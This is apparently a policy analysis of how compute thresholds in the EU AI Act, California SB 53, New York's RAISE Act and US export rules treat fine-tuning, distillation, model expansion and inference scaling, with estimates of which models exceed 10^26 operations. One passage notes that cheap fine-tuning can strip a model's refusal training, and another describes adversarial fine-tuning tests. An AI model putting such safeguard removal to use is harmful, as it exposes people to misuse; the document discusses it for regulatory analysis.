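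For large models, the substitute threshold is much stricter than the real test. If the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, one third of that is 3 × 10^25, so a firm that knows the original figure and adds 2 × 10^25 operations is not a provider. If the firm doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the same work is six times the substitute threshold, and the firm becomes a provider. A firm can therefore take on a provider's duties because the original developer kept the figure secret. It can avoid this by estimating the figure. An open model's parameter count is public, so the firm lacks only the number of training tokens.

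#### What the new provider has to do

Someone who becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model must document the modification, summarise the new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. They do not have to repeat the original provider's work.

If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission justifies this in its guidelines on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including attempts to remove safeguards.

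#### The test the Commission dropped

The Commission first proposed different tests, in a consultation in April and May 2025. A company modifying a model with systemic risk would have become its provider after adding about 3 × 10^24 operations, whatever the size of the original. The firm in the first case, with 2 × 10^25, would have been well over that threshold. For original models below 10^25 operations, the modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25 and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure.

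The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in November 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), and their criteria for modifiers do not include the test based on the sum of original and added compute. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the European threshold, but the company added only 22%, so it is not a provider under the one-third test. The original developer's total remains at 9 × 10^24. Nobody had to assess systemic risk before the modification, and apparently nobody has to afterwards. The Commission could still find the change significant, because one third is only indicative, but it would first have to notice the model. For models near the threshold, the dropped test seems better than its replacement.

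#### Responsibility without a compute test

Two other provisions can decide who is responsible in the EU regardless of how many operations anyone added. The first applies when a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a system and puts that system on the EU market. That company is then the provider of the model, even if it did none of the training.

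In fine-tuning as a service, a customer supplies data and the original developer runs the training on its own machines. The guidelines decide case by case who has modified the model, and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer never holds the weights, so the original developer may count as the modifier and have to include the fine-tuning operations in its own total.

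### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued a short-lived rule that controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, effective January 13, 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control open-weight models whose weights were freely available to the public. Requiring an export licence for those weights would achieve very little, since anyone can download them.

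This rule would not have restricted a hobbyist who posted a modified model online or a firm that published its improved version. If a firm started from public weights but kept its modified weights private, an exclusion for freely available weights would not by itself have covered them. Whether that firm needed a licence would have depended on the rule's detailed conditions for closed models.

Export law has good reason to treat the private version differently, because a foreign buyer cannot already get the firm's improvements. The same test would suit a safety law badly, because publishing a dangerous model makes it available to more people. A safety law that exempted public weights would therefore exempt the models whose misuse is least controlled. The Bureau has since moved to rescind the rule, and the government's regulatory agenda lists it under the title "Rescinding".

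### Whose compute counts under SB 53

California's current law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so how fine-tuning counts depends on the law's definitions. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model or begun to, and the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" on it must reach the level in the definition of a frontier model. The word "person" ties the compute to whoever did the training.

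The definition of a frontier model, by contrast, adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the preceding model need not be the developer's own. For the firm in the first case, the natural reading is that both amounts count toward the model, which at 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model. But neither the firm, which used only 2 × 10^25 operations, nor the original company, which used 9 × 10^25, is a frontier developer. SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, so nobody is required to publish a transparency report or disclose an incident for this model.

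A regulator could resist this conclusion. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule that adds the original run. On that reading, a person who modifies a model counts as having used the whole total. The regulator could then use the word "material" to exclude hobbyists, since 10^20 operations are hardly a material modification of a model of that size. This would produce sensible results in both cases.

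The reading that compute follows the model is still the weaker one. If it were right, the legislators could have ended the definition at "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and the extra words about what the person has used would be unnecessary. In its 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's main targets as "those who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". That fits a company with an enormous cluster much better than someone who downloads a model trained on one. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

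New York's amended RAISE Act should give the same answer. The argument is less certain in Illinois, whose definition omits the words about intent.

#### What the original developer still owes

In the second case, the company that trained the open model with 2 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer whatever the hobbyist does. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Publishing weights is therefore deployment, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm to which a developer's deployment materially contributes. A large frontier developer that ignored foreseeable modifications would leave out part of the risk its framework is supposed to address.

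The original developer's duties after release are less clear. It must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a copy modified by someone else still counts as one of them. One type of incident is unauthorised modification of the weights that results in death or injury, but an open licence normally authorises modification. A catastrophe would count as an incident under another category, if the copy still counts as the original developer's model.

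SB 53 requires less of the original developer than SB 1047 would have. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 relies on policies and reports and imposes no downstream liability on them.

### The two cases under each rule

The table shows who would have duties for the modified model or the original. This assumes that the models are general-purpose and on the relevant market, and that computing costs $2 per chip-hour.

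| Rule | Firm adds 2 × 10^25 to a model at 9 × 10^25 | Hobbyist adds 10^20 to a model at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute follows the model (hypothetical) | Firm | Hobbyist and original developer |
| Each party counts its own (hypothetical) | Nobody | Original developer |
| California SB 1047, final text | Probably nobody | Original developer |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | Original developer | Original developer |
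| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | Firm and original developer | Original developer |
| US export rule, weights published | No control on the weights | No control on the weights |
| US export rule, weights kept private | Depends on the conditions for closed models | Depends on the conditions for closed models |
| California SB 53 | Probably nobody | Original developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Probably nobody | Original developer |
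| Illinois SB 315 | Uncertain | Original developer; probably not the hobbyist |

None of the actual safety laws clearly makes the hobbyist a regulated developer. Legislators seem to have worried most about burdening small users of open models, and they have largely avoided doing so. They have done less about the firm that spends $28 million and ends up with a model above the American threshold.

The EU does better in the first case only because its main threshold is ten times lower. The original model, at 9 × 10^25 operations, already counts as having systemic risk under the AI Act, so its developer has duties before the firm fine-tunes it. The one-third rule matters only if the original figure is unknown.

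The firm's fine-tuning used 22% of the original compute, which is below the European threshold of one third but above the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start to count fine-tuning. If their rule were applied to fine-tuning another company's model, this model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The rule would determine which operations count toward the model but leave open the harder question of who is responsible for it.

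### Models built in stages

Companies could also divide the training deliberately. The three companies that each perform 4 × 10^25 operations produce a model above the American threshold, but on the better reading of SB 53, none of them is a frontier developer. SB 1047 partly addressed this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so three companies with a common plan could have counted as one developer. SB 53 doesn't define "person", and it combines affiliated companies when measuring revenue but has no rule for combining their compute. A court might still treat an obvious scheme as the work of a single developer, but the text gives little support for doing so.

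The European guidelines address planned cooperation more directly. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself.

Unplanned chains are more difficult. Suppose four unrelated companies modify a model one after another, each adding 30% to the total compute it receives. If the first model took 9 × 10^25 operations, the last one has a total of about 2.6 × 10^26, almost three times as much, although each company added less than a third of the compute in the model it started from. The guidelines compare a modification with "the original model", but don't specify which model that is in a chain. If it is always the first model, the second company already exceeds the one-third threshold, because it adds 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of 9 × 10^25. Under that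 reading, the total couldn't grow indefinitely without a company becoming a new provider, but each company would need to know the history of the model it downloaded.

SB 53 has another gap that could matter even when one company passes 10^26 on its own. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. A company could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and pass it to an independent partner, which could add 10^25 operations and release it. Under a literal reading, neither would have to publish a transparency report, because the first company has not deployed the model and the partner is not a frontier developer. The first company would still have a frontier developer's other duties, and a court might well disregard the arrangement.

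A better rule for staged training would combine the two simple ones. It would add up every party's operations to decide whether the model is covered, then place duties on a modifier only if its own contribution exceeded a minimum. With a minimum of 10^25 operations, the firm in the first case would be responsible for its model and the hobbyist would not. The companies that divided a run into three equal parts would no longer avoid coverage, because the last of them would take the total past the threshold with a contribution well above the minimum. This rule would work only if developers disclosed the training compute of the models they publish, since modifiers need that figure to calculate the total.

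### Small modifications that matter

A minimum contribution makes sense if small amounts of compute make small differences, which is broadly true for general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the accepted view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. They cite interpretability research that found fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms more than it creates new ones.

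Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, usually in the later stages, but this training changes how a model responds without reliably erasing what it has learned. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can undo the refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Someone who has the weights can do this without oversight, and nobody can recall the altered copy once it is in circulation. Fine-tuning can also improve a narrow skill, including a dangerous one, with far less compute than a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations or one third of the original compute.

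Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would not solve this. A threshold of 10^20 operations would cover jobs that cost $139, nearly all of them harmless. Someone who fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards would also be unlikely to report it.

The usual reply is to place the duty on the original developer, who decides whether to publish the weights and can test beforehand what happens when others alter them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a safety report on its open-weight models, describes such a test. OpenAI acted as an attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks. Its internal safety group concluded that even with OpenAI's own advanced training methods, the model did not reach the level the company classes as "High" in either area. The result is evidence against the idea that a little fine-tuning makes any open model highly dangerous.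 But it covers only one model and the methods OpenAI had at the time, and people can keep trying new methods on published weights for years.

If the original developer must answer for everything strangers do with a model, it may decide not to publish the weights, and researchers would lose models they can study and adapt. SB 1047 tried to limit this burden by requiring reasonable care and excluding harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable. That seems a fair division of responsibility for small modifications such as the hobbyist's, but it is less fair for a modification costing tens of millions of dollars, which the original developer can neither predict nor test in advance.

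The reply also holds only if the law covers the original developer. Under the state laws, a company that publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to test how the model behaves after fine-tuning, even if others can easily remove its safeguards.

A regulator could instead look at what the modification did. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. A framework in the same collection of studies as their report classifies modified models by changes in their behaviour. A test based on behaviour could detect a modification that used 10^20 operations to remove safeguards, which no practical compute threshold can do. But someone would have to test the model before and after each modification, and there may be nobody able to do this when people alter open models privately.

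## Distillation, model reuse and computing at run time

Fine-tuning adds operations to a model's total, even where the law is unclear about who is responsible for them. Other methods make a model more capable through operations that belong to a different model or are performed after training ends. Pistillo and Villalobos classify the methods that can weaken a compute threshold as fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using extra inference compute (computation spent running a trained model). Distillation is the most important kind of reuse.

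### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest way is to collect the teacher's answers to many questions and fine-tune the student on them. This requires only text, so it works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid online service. A developer with fuller access can also use the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone, because they show which alternatives were nearly as likely.

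A student model that only imitates finished answers gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher model grades every token by how likely the teacher was to write it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical report from the AI company Thinking Machines, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which typically gives one score to a whole attempt. For a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens, the student receives 2,000 grades from the teacher instead of one low score.

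Developers often combine the methods. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of Chinese open models, six smaller models first learned from the written answers of larger ones. The smaller models then wrote their own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities.

### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten, but some of their evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They report that Orca, a model trained on outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and that MiniMA, another distilled model, took a fiftieth of its teacher's. These comparisons show how much less compute a student used than its teacher, but not how much an equally good model would have needed without a teacher. They also plot results from an experiment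 that does measure this, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

The savings are larger in the later stages of training. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning brought a small model to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to raise the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 70%, which took about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, half of them performed by the teacher. The company estimates that further fine-tuning on written answers would have taken 9 times as many operations, or 30 times as many including those used to write the answers. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports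 matching or beating on-policy distillation with up to 7.3 times fewer chip-hours.

None of these savings cuts a model's total training compute by a factor of ten. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, almost 300 times as many as the distillation stage in the Thinking Machines experiment. But the later stages of training now use more compute than they used to, and reducing it can bring a large model below the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and would need another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If distillation achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, the total is 8.4 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26.

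### A student of a model above the line

Consider a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer trains a new student with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all of which the teacher writes or grades. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the compute involved. With the usual approximations it becomes:

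total ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

| Included in the count | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

California's SB 53 probably counts only the first row, which leaves the student at about a fortieth of the 10^26 threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to run the teacher if the resulting data stays private, which puts the student just above 10^25 operations. Neither counts the compute used to train the teacher.

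The developer in this example is still a frontier developer in California because it trained the teacher. If it never releases the teacher, it does not have to publish a transparency report for either model. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "incognito". Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a European version in which a company trains a teacher above 10^25 operations, never markets it in the EU, and instead sells a student there that falls below the threshold. Harned adds that this may not work, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by its abilities. The American state laws do not give regulators that power.

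### New York's distillation clause

The original RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate passed it, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

The act defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run. Training the student in the example costs about $3.3 million, which is under the minimum, and running the teacher costs another $11 million. The clause would have covered the student only if the cost of running the teacher counted as part of the student's final run. In on-policy distillation it clearly would count, since the teacher scores the student's outputs during training. If the teacher had generated all its answers months earlier, the developer could have argued that the cost didn't count.

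The definition of distillation was also narrow. It required a "supervised learning technique" in which a larger model trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. On-policy distillation shares much of its procedure with reinforcement learning, so a developer could have disputed the word "supervised". Applying the definition would also have required testing whether the two models had similar capabilities, and a compute threshold is supposed to postpone such testing. The clause covered only models distilled from a model that had itself passed 10^26 operations and $100 million, so it did not extend to models distilled from those smaller models.

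The act's separate $100 million threshold for total spending would also have excluded most companies that only distilled other developers' models. The main target was a large company releasing a compact version of its own largest model.

An earlier New York State Senate text put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer, and some later summaries still place it there even though it moved during drafting.

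When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The complaint fits the distillation clause, though the quoted passage doesn't single it out. The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's counting rule, which adds to the original training run only the operations used for later modifications of a preceding model. A student model that starts from random parameters is not a modified version of its teacher, so its total excludes the teacher's operations.

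### Whether the teacher's compute should count

Adding the teacher's whole training compute to the student's would close the gap, but it would overstate what the student can do. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters and compared distillation with ordinary training on equal compute budgets. When the budget had to cover training the teacher, the best student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained directly. A student with a combined total of 2.1 × 10^26 operations is therefore likely to be weaker than a model trained directly with that much compute. Their experiments concerned pretraining, so the results may not hold for distilling reasoning skills.

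The same result implies that a company trying to evade the threshold would waste compute if it trained a teacher solely to produce one student below it. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, as when a company has a large model for its own staff or its best-paying customers.

Adding the teacher's compute also creates practical problems. If a developer makes ten students from one teacher, each student's total would include the teacher's full 2 × 10^26 operations. If the teacher's compute were divided among the students instead, a developer could lower every student's total by making more students. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have a model above the threshold. A student's developer also often can't know how much compute the teacher used. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small mathematics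 model, notes that developers get a proprietary teacher's outputs through a paid interface. The teacher's size and training compute may remain secret.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two amendments that avoid the addition. The first would regulate any reused model whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own total. The second would divide the threshold by the saving, giving reused models a limit of 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student in the example, at 2.4 × 10^24 operations, would be under the lower American limit, so only the first amendment would cover it in the United States.

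They considered a lower limit manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations. That argument is much weaker now. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey on a platform for sharing models, finds distillation in the later training of many leading models, so a special limit for distilled models would now almost be the general limit.

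The rule based on the teacher model looks more workable if it applies only when the same company, or an affiliate, made both models, and only above a minimum cost that includes the cost of running the teacher. The company would then have all the figures it needed, and hobbyists would be exempt. Models distilled from other companies' models would remain uncovered unless developers had to disclose enough about their models for others to do the calculation.

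### Reusing and expanding earlier models

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two other kinds of reuse, both from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns a task from trained models' demonstrations and may surpass them. In one experiment, the new model matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished 42% ahead of it. Reincarnation uses the results of earlier training to speed up a new run. It reduced the training needed to match the earlier model by a factor of 10 to 15, but the training needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. The second figure is more relevant to a developer trying to advance.

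Developers have since combined these methods with distillation. The Hugging Face survey describes a common approach in which a developer makes several copies of a base model, trains each with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or programming, and then distils them all into a single student. DeepSeek-V4 was made this way, as was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, so New York's original definition would not have covered this approach.

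With this recipe, it is unclear whether the specialists' training counts toward the student's total. Suppose the base model took 7 × 10^25 operations, ten specialists took 4 × 10^24 each, and the final distillation took 10^24. The total is 7.1 × 10^25 without the specialists' training and 1.11 × 10^26 with it, which is above the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 counts modifications to a preceding model, but the developer trained the specialists by modifying other copies, so that training may not count. The Commission's broad definition gives a stronger basis for including it, because it treats everything a provider develops from one pretraining run as the same model.

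A teacher can even be smaller than its student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, measured how this shifted its probabilities, and taught a 7-billion-parameter model to shift its own the same way. The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 chips. The compute-heavy trial and error took place on the small model, where each token needs about a fifth as many operations.

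In model expansion, the developer copies a small trained model's parameters into part of a larger network, adds new ones, and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. The 76% figure is for an image model, and the same technique saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. Whether such savings hold at 10^26 operations is unknown.

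A cumulative count includes the operations used before and after a model is expanded, and SB 53's "other material modifications" probably covers both as well. No existing definition adjusts for the compute that expansion saves. If expansion halves the compute required, a model with a total of 6 × 10^25 could match one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

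### Reasoning longer and running more copies

A model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first reasons for 500,000 tokens, it uses about 4 × 10^17, a thousand times as many. The longer reasoning lets it break a problem into steps, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail, without changing its parameters or adding to its training compute.

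Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of solving a problem. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. The user must also be able to recognise the correct solution, which is easier in programming and mathematics, where software can check the result.

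Users can also combine different models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers passed answers among six open models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat responses, although none of the six exceeded 10^26 operations. Harm can also grow with the number of copies running at once, even when no single answer improves. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives cyberattacks and personalised disinformation as examples.

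Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Gains then usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

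effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations performs like one trained with 10^26 if it uses about 27 times the usual inference compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the inference compute, though the formula gives about 6 × 10^26. The rule rests on research from 2021 and 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Ord reports that many techniques hit plateaus, but that developers were rapidly raising those plateaus. He also reports that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

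The inference compute needed for this extra ability limits how widely anyone can use it. If every task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. As Ord points out, someone who steals or downloads the model needs that compute too. But a person with one important task, such as finding a flaw in a particular piece of software, may be willing to use that much.

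Inference can also produce a lasting improvement. A developer can let a model reason at great length, keep the best answers, and train a new model to give them directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Ord thinks this loop could lead to very rapid progress.

### Proposals to account for inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none mentions inference. The current state laws also count only computing used for training. New York's original act came closest to an exception. It required testing procedures to assess whether someone could run a model "with increased computational resources", or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This requirement applied only to models the act already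 covered, and the 2026 amendments removed it.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference into its training equivalent and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 at run time. Raising that a thousandfold is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so the law would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 operations. (They give the raised run-time figure as 10^15, but a thousandfold increase makes it 10^14.) They acknowledge that regulators would struggle to apply this to mathematics and coding, where the conversion could affect hundreds of much smaller models.

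A more basic difficulty, according to Ord, is that a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used a model, whereas existing thresholds identify dangerous models themselves. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer of an open model could not know which. Ord suggests covering models pretrained with more than 10^26 operations, along with models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A developer would at least know which category its model was in. But training models to reason has become common, so the lower figure might apply to most new general-purpose models.

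Ansari would keep training compute as a preliminary filter and govern inference separately. The paper assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. That rating covers only the technology and is little guide to how well it would withstand a determined opponent. Ansari judges none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also based on commercial services, and many of the controls are less effective when people run open models on their own machines.

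### Ordinary engineering

Most developers have reasons other than evasion to use these methods, which Pistillo and Villalobos describe as potential legal loopholes. A student with a tenth of its teacher's active parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to run for every answer. Specialist teachers help a developer combine skills that successive rounds of reinforcement learning would otherwise degrade. Customers pay for longer reasoning because it gives better answers. Developers would do all this even if no compute threshold existed, and a law that penalised it would discourage cheaper models that use less energy.

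That is a good argument against treating the methods as misconduct, but it doesn't justify a definition that ignores them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that training thresholds work only if models below the line remain safe. A small student model with a dangerous ability breaks that condition, whatever its developer intended. Limiting the rule to deliberate avoidance would not help much, because a regulator would have to prove why a company had made a smaller model, and the company could nearly always cite lower running costs as an innocent reason.

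## Which models fall above and below 10^26

At the start of 2025, more than a year after Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold, nobody outside the leading companies knew of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Public estimates have since put several models above the threshold, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year were below it.

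### Models with public estimates

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was probably the first model to cross the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 to 5 × 10^26 operations. The hardware method makes that plausible, since xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would perform about 4.1 × 10^26 operations in 120 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

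Newer models did not always use more compute. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because the later stages of training offered better returns at the time than a larger pretraining run.

| Model | Released | Operations | Basis | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low confidence | Below |
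| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's published figures | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's published figures | Below |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Above |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Above |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Below |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 2026 | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | A supposition by Nesov | Probably above |

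The figures for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 cover only pretraining, while Anthropic's statement also covers later training. Anyone can recalculate the figures for the two open models from their numbers of active parameters and training tokens. For the other models, outsiders rely on indirect evidence or the company's own statements.

### Forecasts of how many models would cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. It also forecasts that the number of models crossing each threshold will increase every year. But for a relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, its median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models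 a year.

The forecast for models above 10^25 operations looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 of them by June 2025, and about two a month appeared during 2024. At that rate, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range. Reaching the middle would require models to appear faster.

The forecast for 10^26 is much harder to score because the companies most likely to cross that line usually keep their totals secret. A forecaster would expect a leading developer with many releases a year to supply a good share of the count, but most of Anthropic's releases in 2026 add nothing to it. This is evidence for the lower part of the range, though it comes from only one company, two years remain, and larger runs are on the way. Nesov, a forum commenter who makes detailed compute estimates, expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run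 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, and had earlier expected a leading model of 2027 to use about 6 × 10^27.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026, that the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss curve the same day. backslashN quotes McCandlish as saying that "in many cases" the models had used "considerably less". According to IT之家, he said that outsiders generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He acknowledged that publishing the information hurt the company competitively, but considered the matter too important to keep secret any longer.

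backslashN says the figure includes reinforcement learning and links to a follow-up post from McCandlish's account. A total for pretraining alone would not have shown which models SB 53 covers.

Anthropic did not give a total for any single model, name the models above 10^26, or explain how it counted operations. It is unclear whether the totals include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, the computing used to write synthetic data, or the work of a teacher model. The teacher model's work could be important. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from the pretrained version of Mythos 5, a larger Claude model. If so, some of the ability of a model below 10^26 may come from operations counted in another model's total.

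The word "most" also allows for exceptions. According to Nesov, the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations to train its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. The models below 10^26 would then be the earlier Opus versions, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Anthropic can also publish safety reports on smaller models. A published report therefore does not show that a model is above the threshold.

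In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature said that smaller companies' models, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The findings did not cover models that were both below the compute threshold and at the frontier. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators had dropped such models from an earlier draft to meet opponents' objections.

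### Why the outside estimates were too high

Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov started by estimating how much computation each token takes, using the price per token, an assumed profit margin and an assumed chip efficiency. From that, Nesov estimated that the model has 650 billion active parameters.

The next step was to assume how much data a developer would use for a model of that size. If the number of training tokens is a fixed multiple of the active parameters, the parameter method becomes:

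training compute ≈ 6 × tokens per parameter × (active parameters)²

With 120 tokens per parameter, a model with 650 billion active parameters takes about 3.0 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7.3 × 10^25. The lower ratio halves the total, and the smaller size roughly halves it again, because compute at a fixed ratio grows with the square of the number of parameters.

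Nesov revised the size estimate after assuming that the chips run at about 40% of their capacity when serving customers, rather than 60% to 70%. If the chips are less efficient, each token costs more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model.

| Active parameters | At 60 tokens per parameter | At 120 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 450 billion | 7.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 650 billion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

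Only one of the four combinations falls below 10^26. Nesov chose it after learning the answer, so its agreement with Anthropic's statement does not confirm the individual assumptions. That estimate also covers only pretraining, and would allow about 2.7 × 10^25 operations of later training before the model exceeded the threshold.

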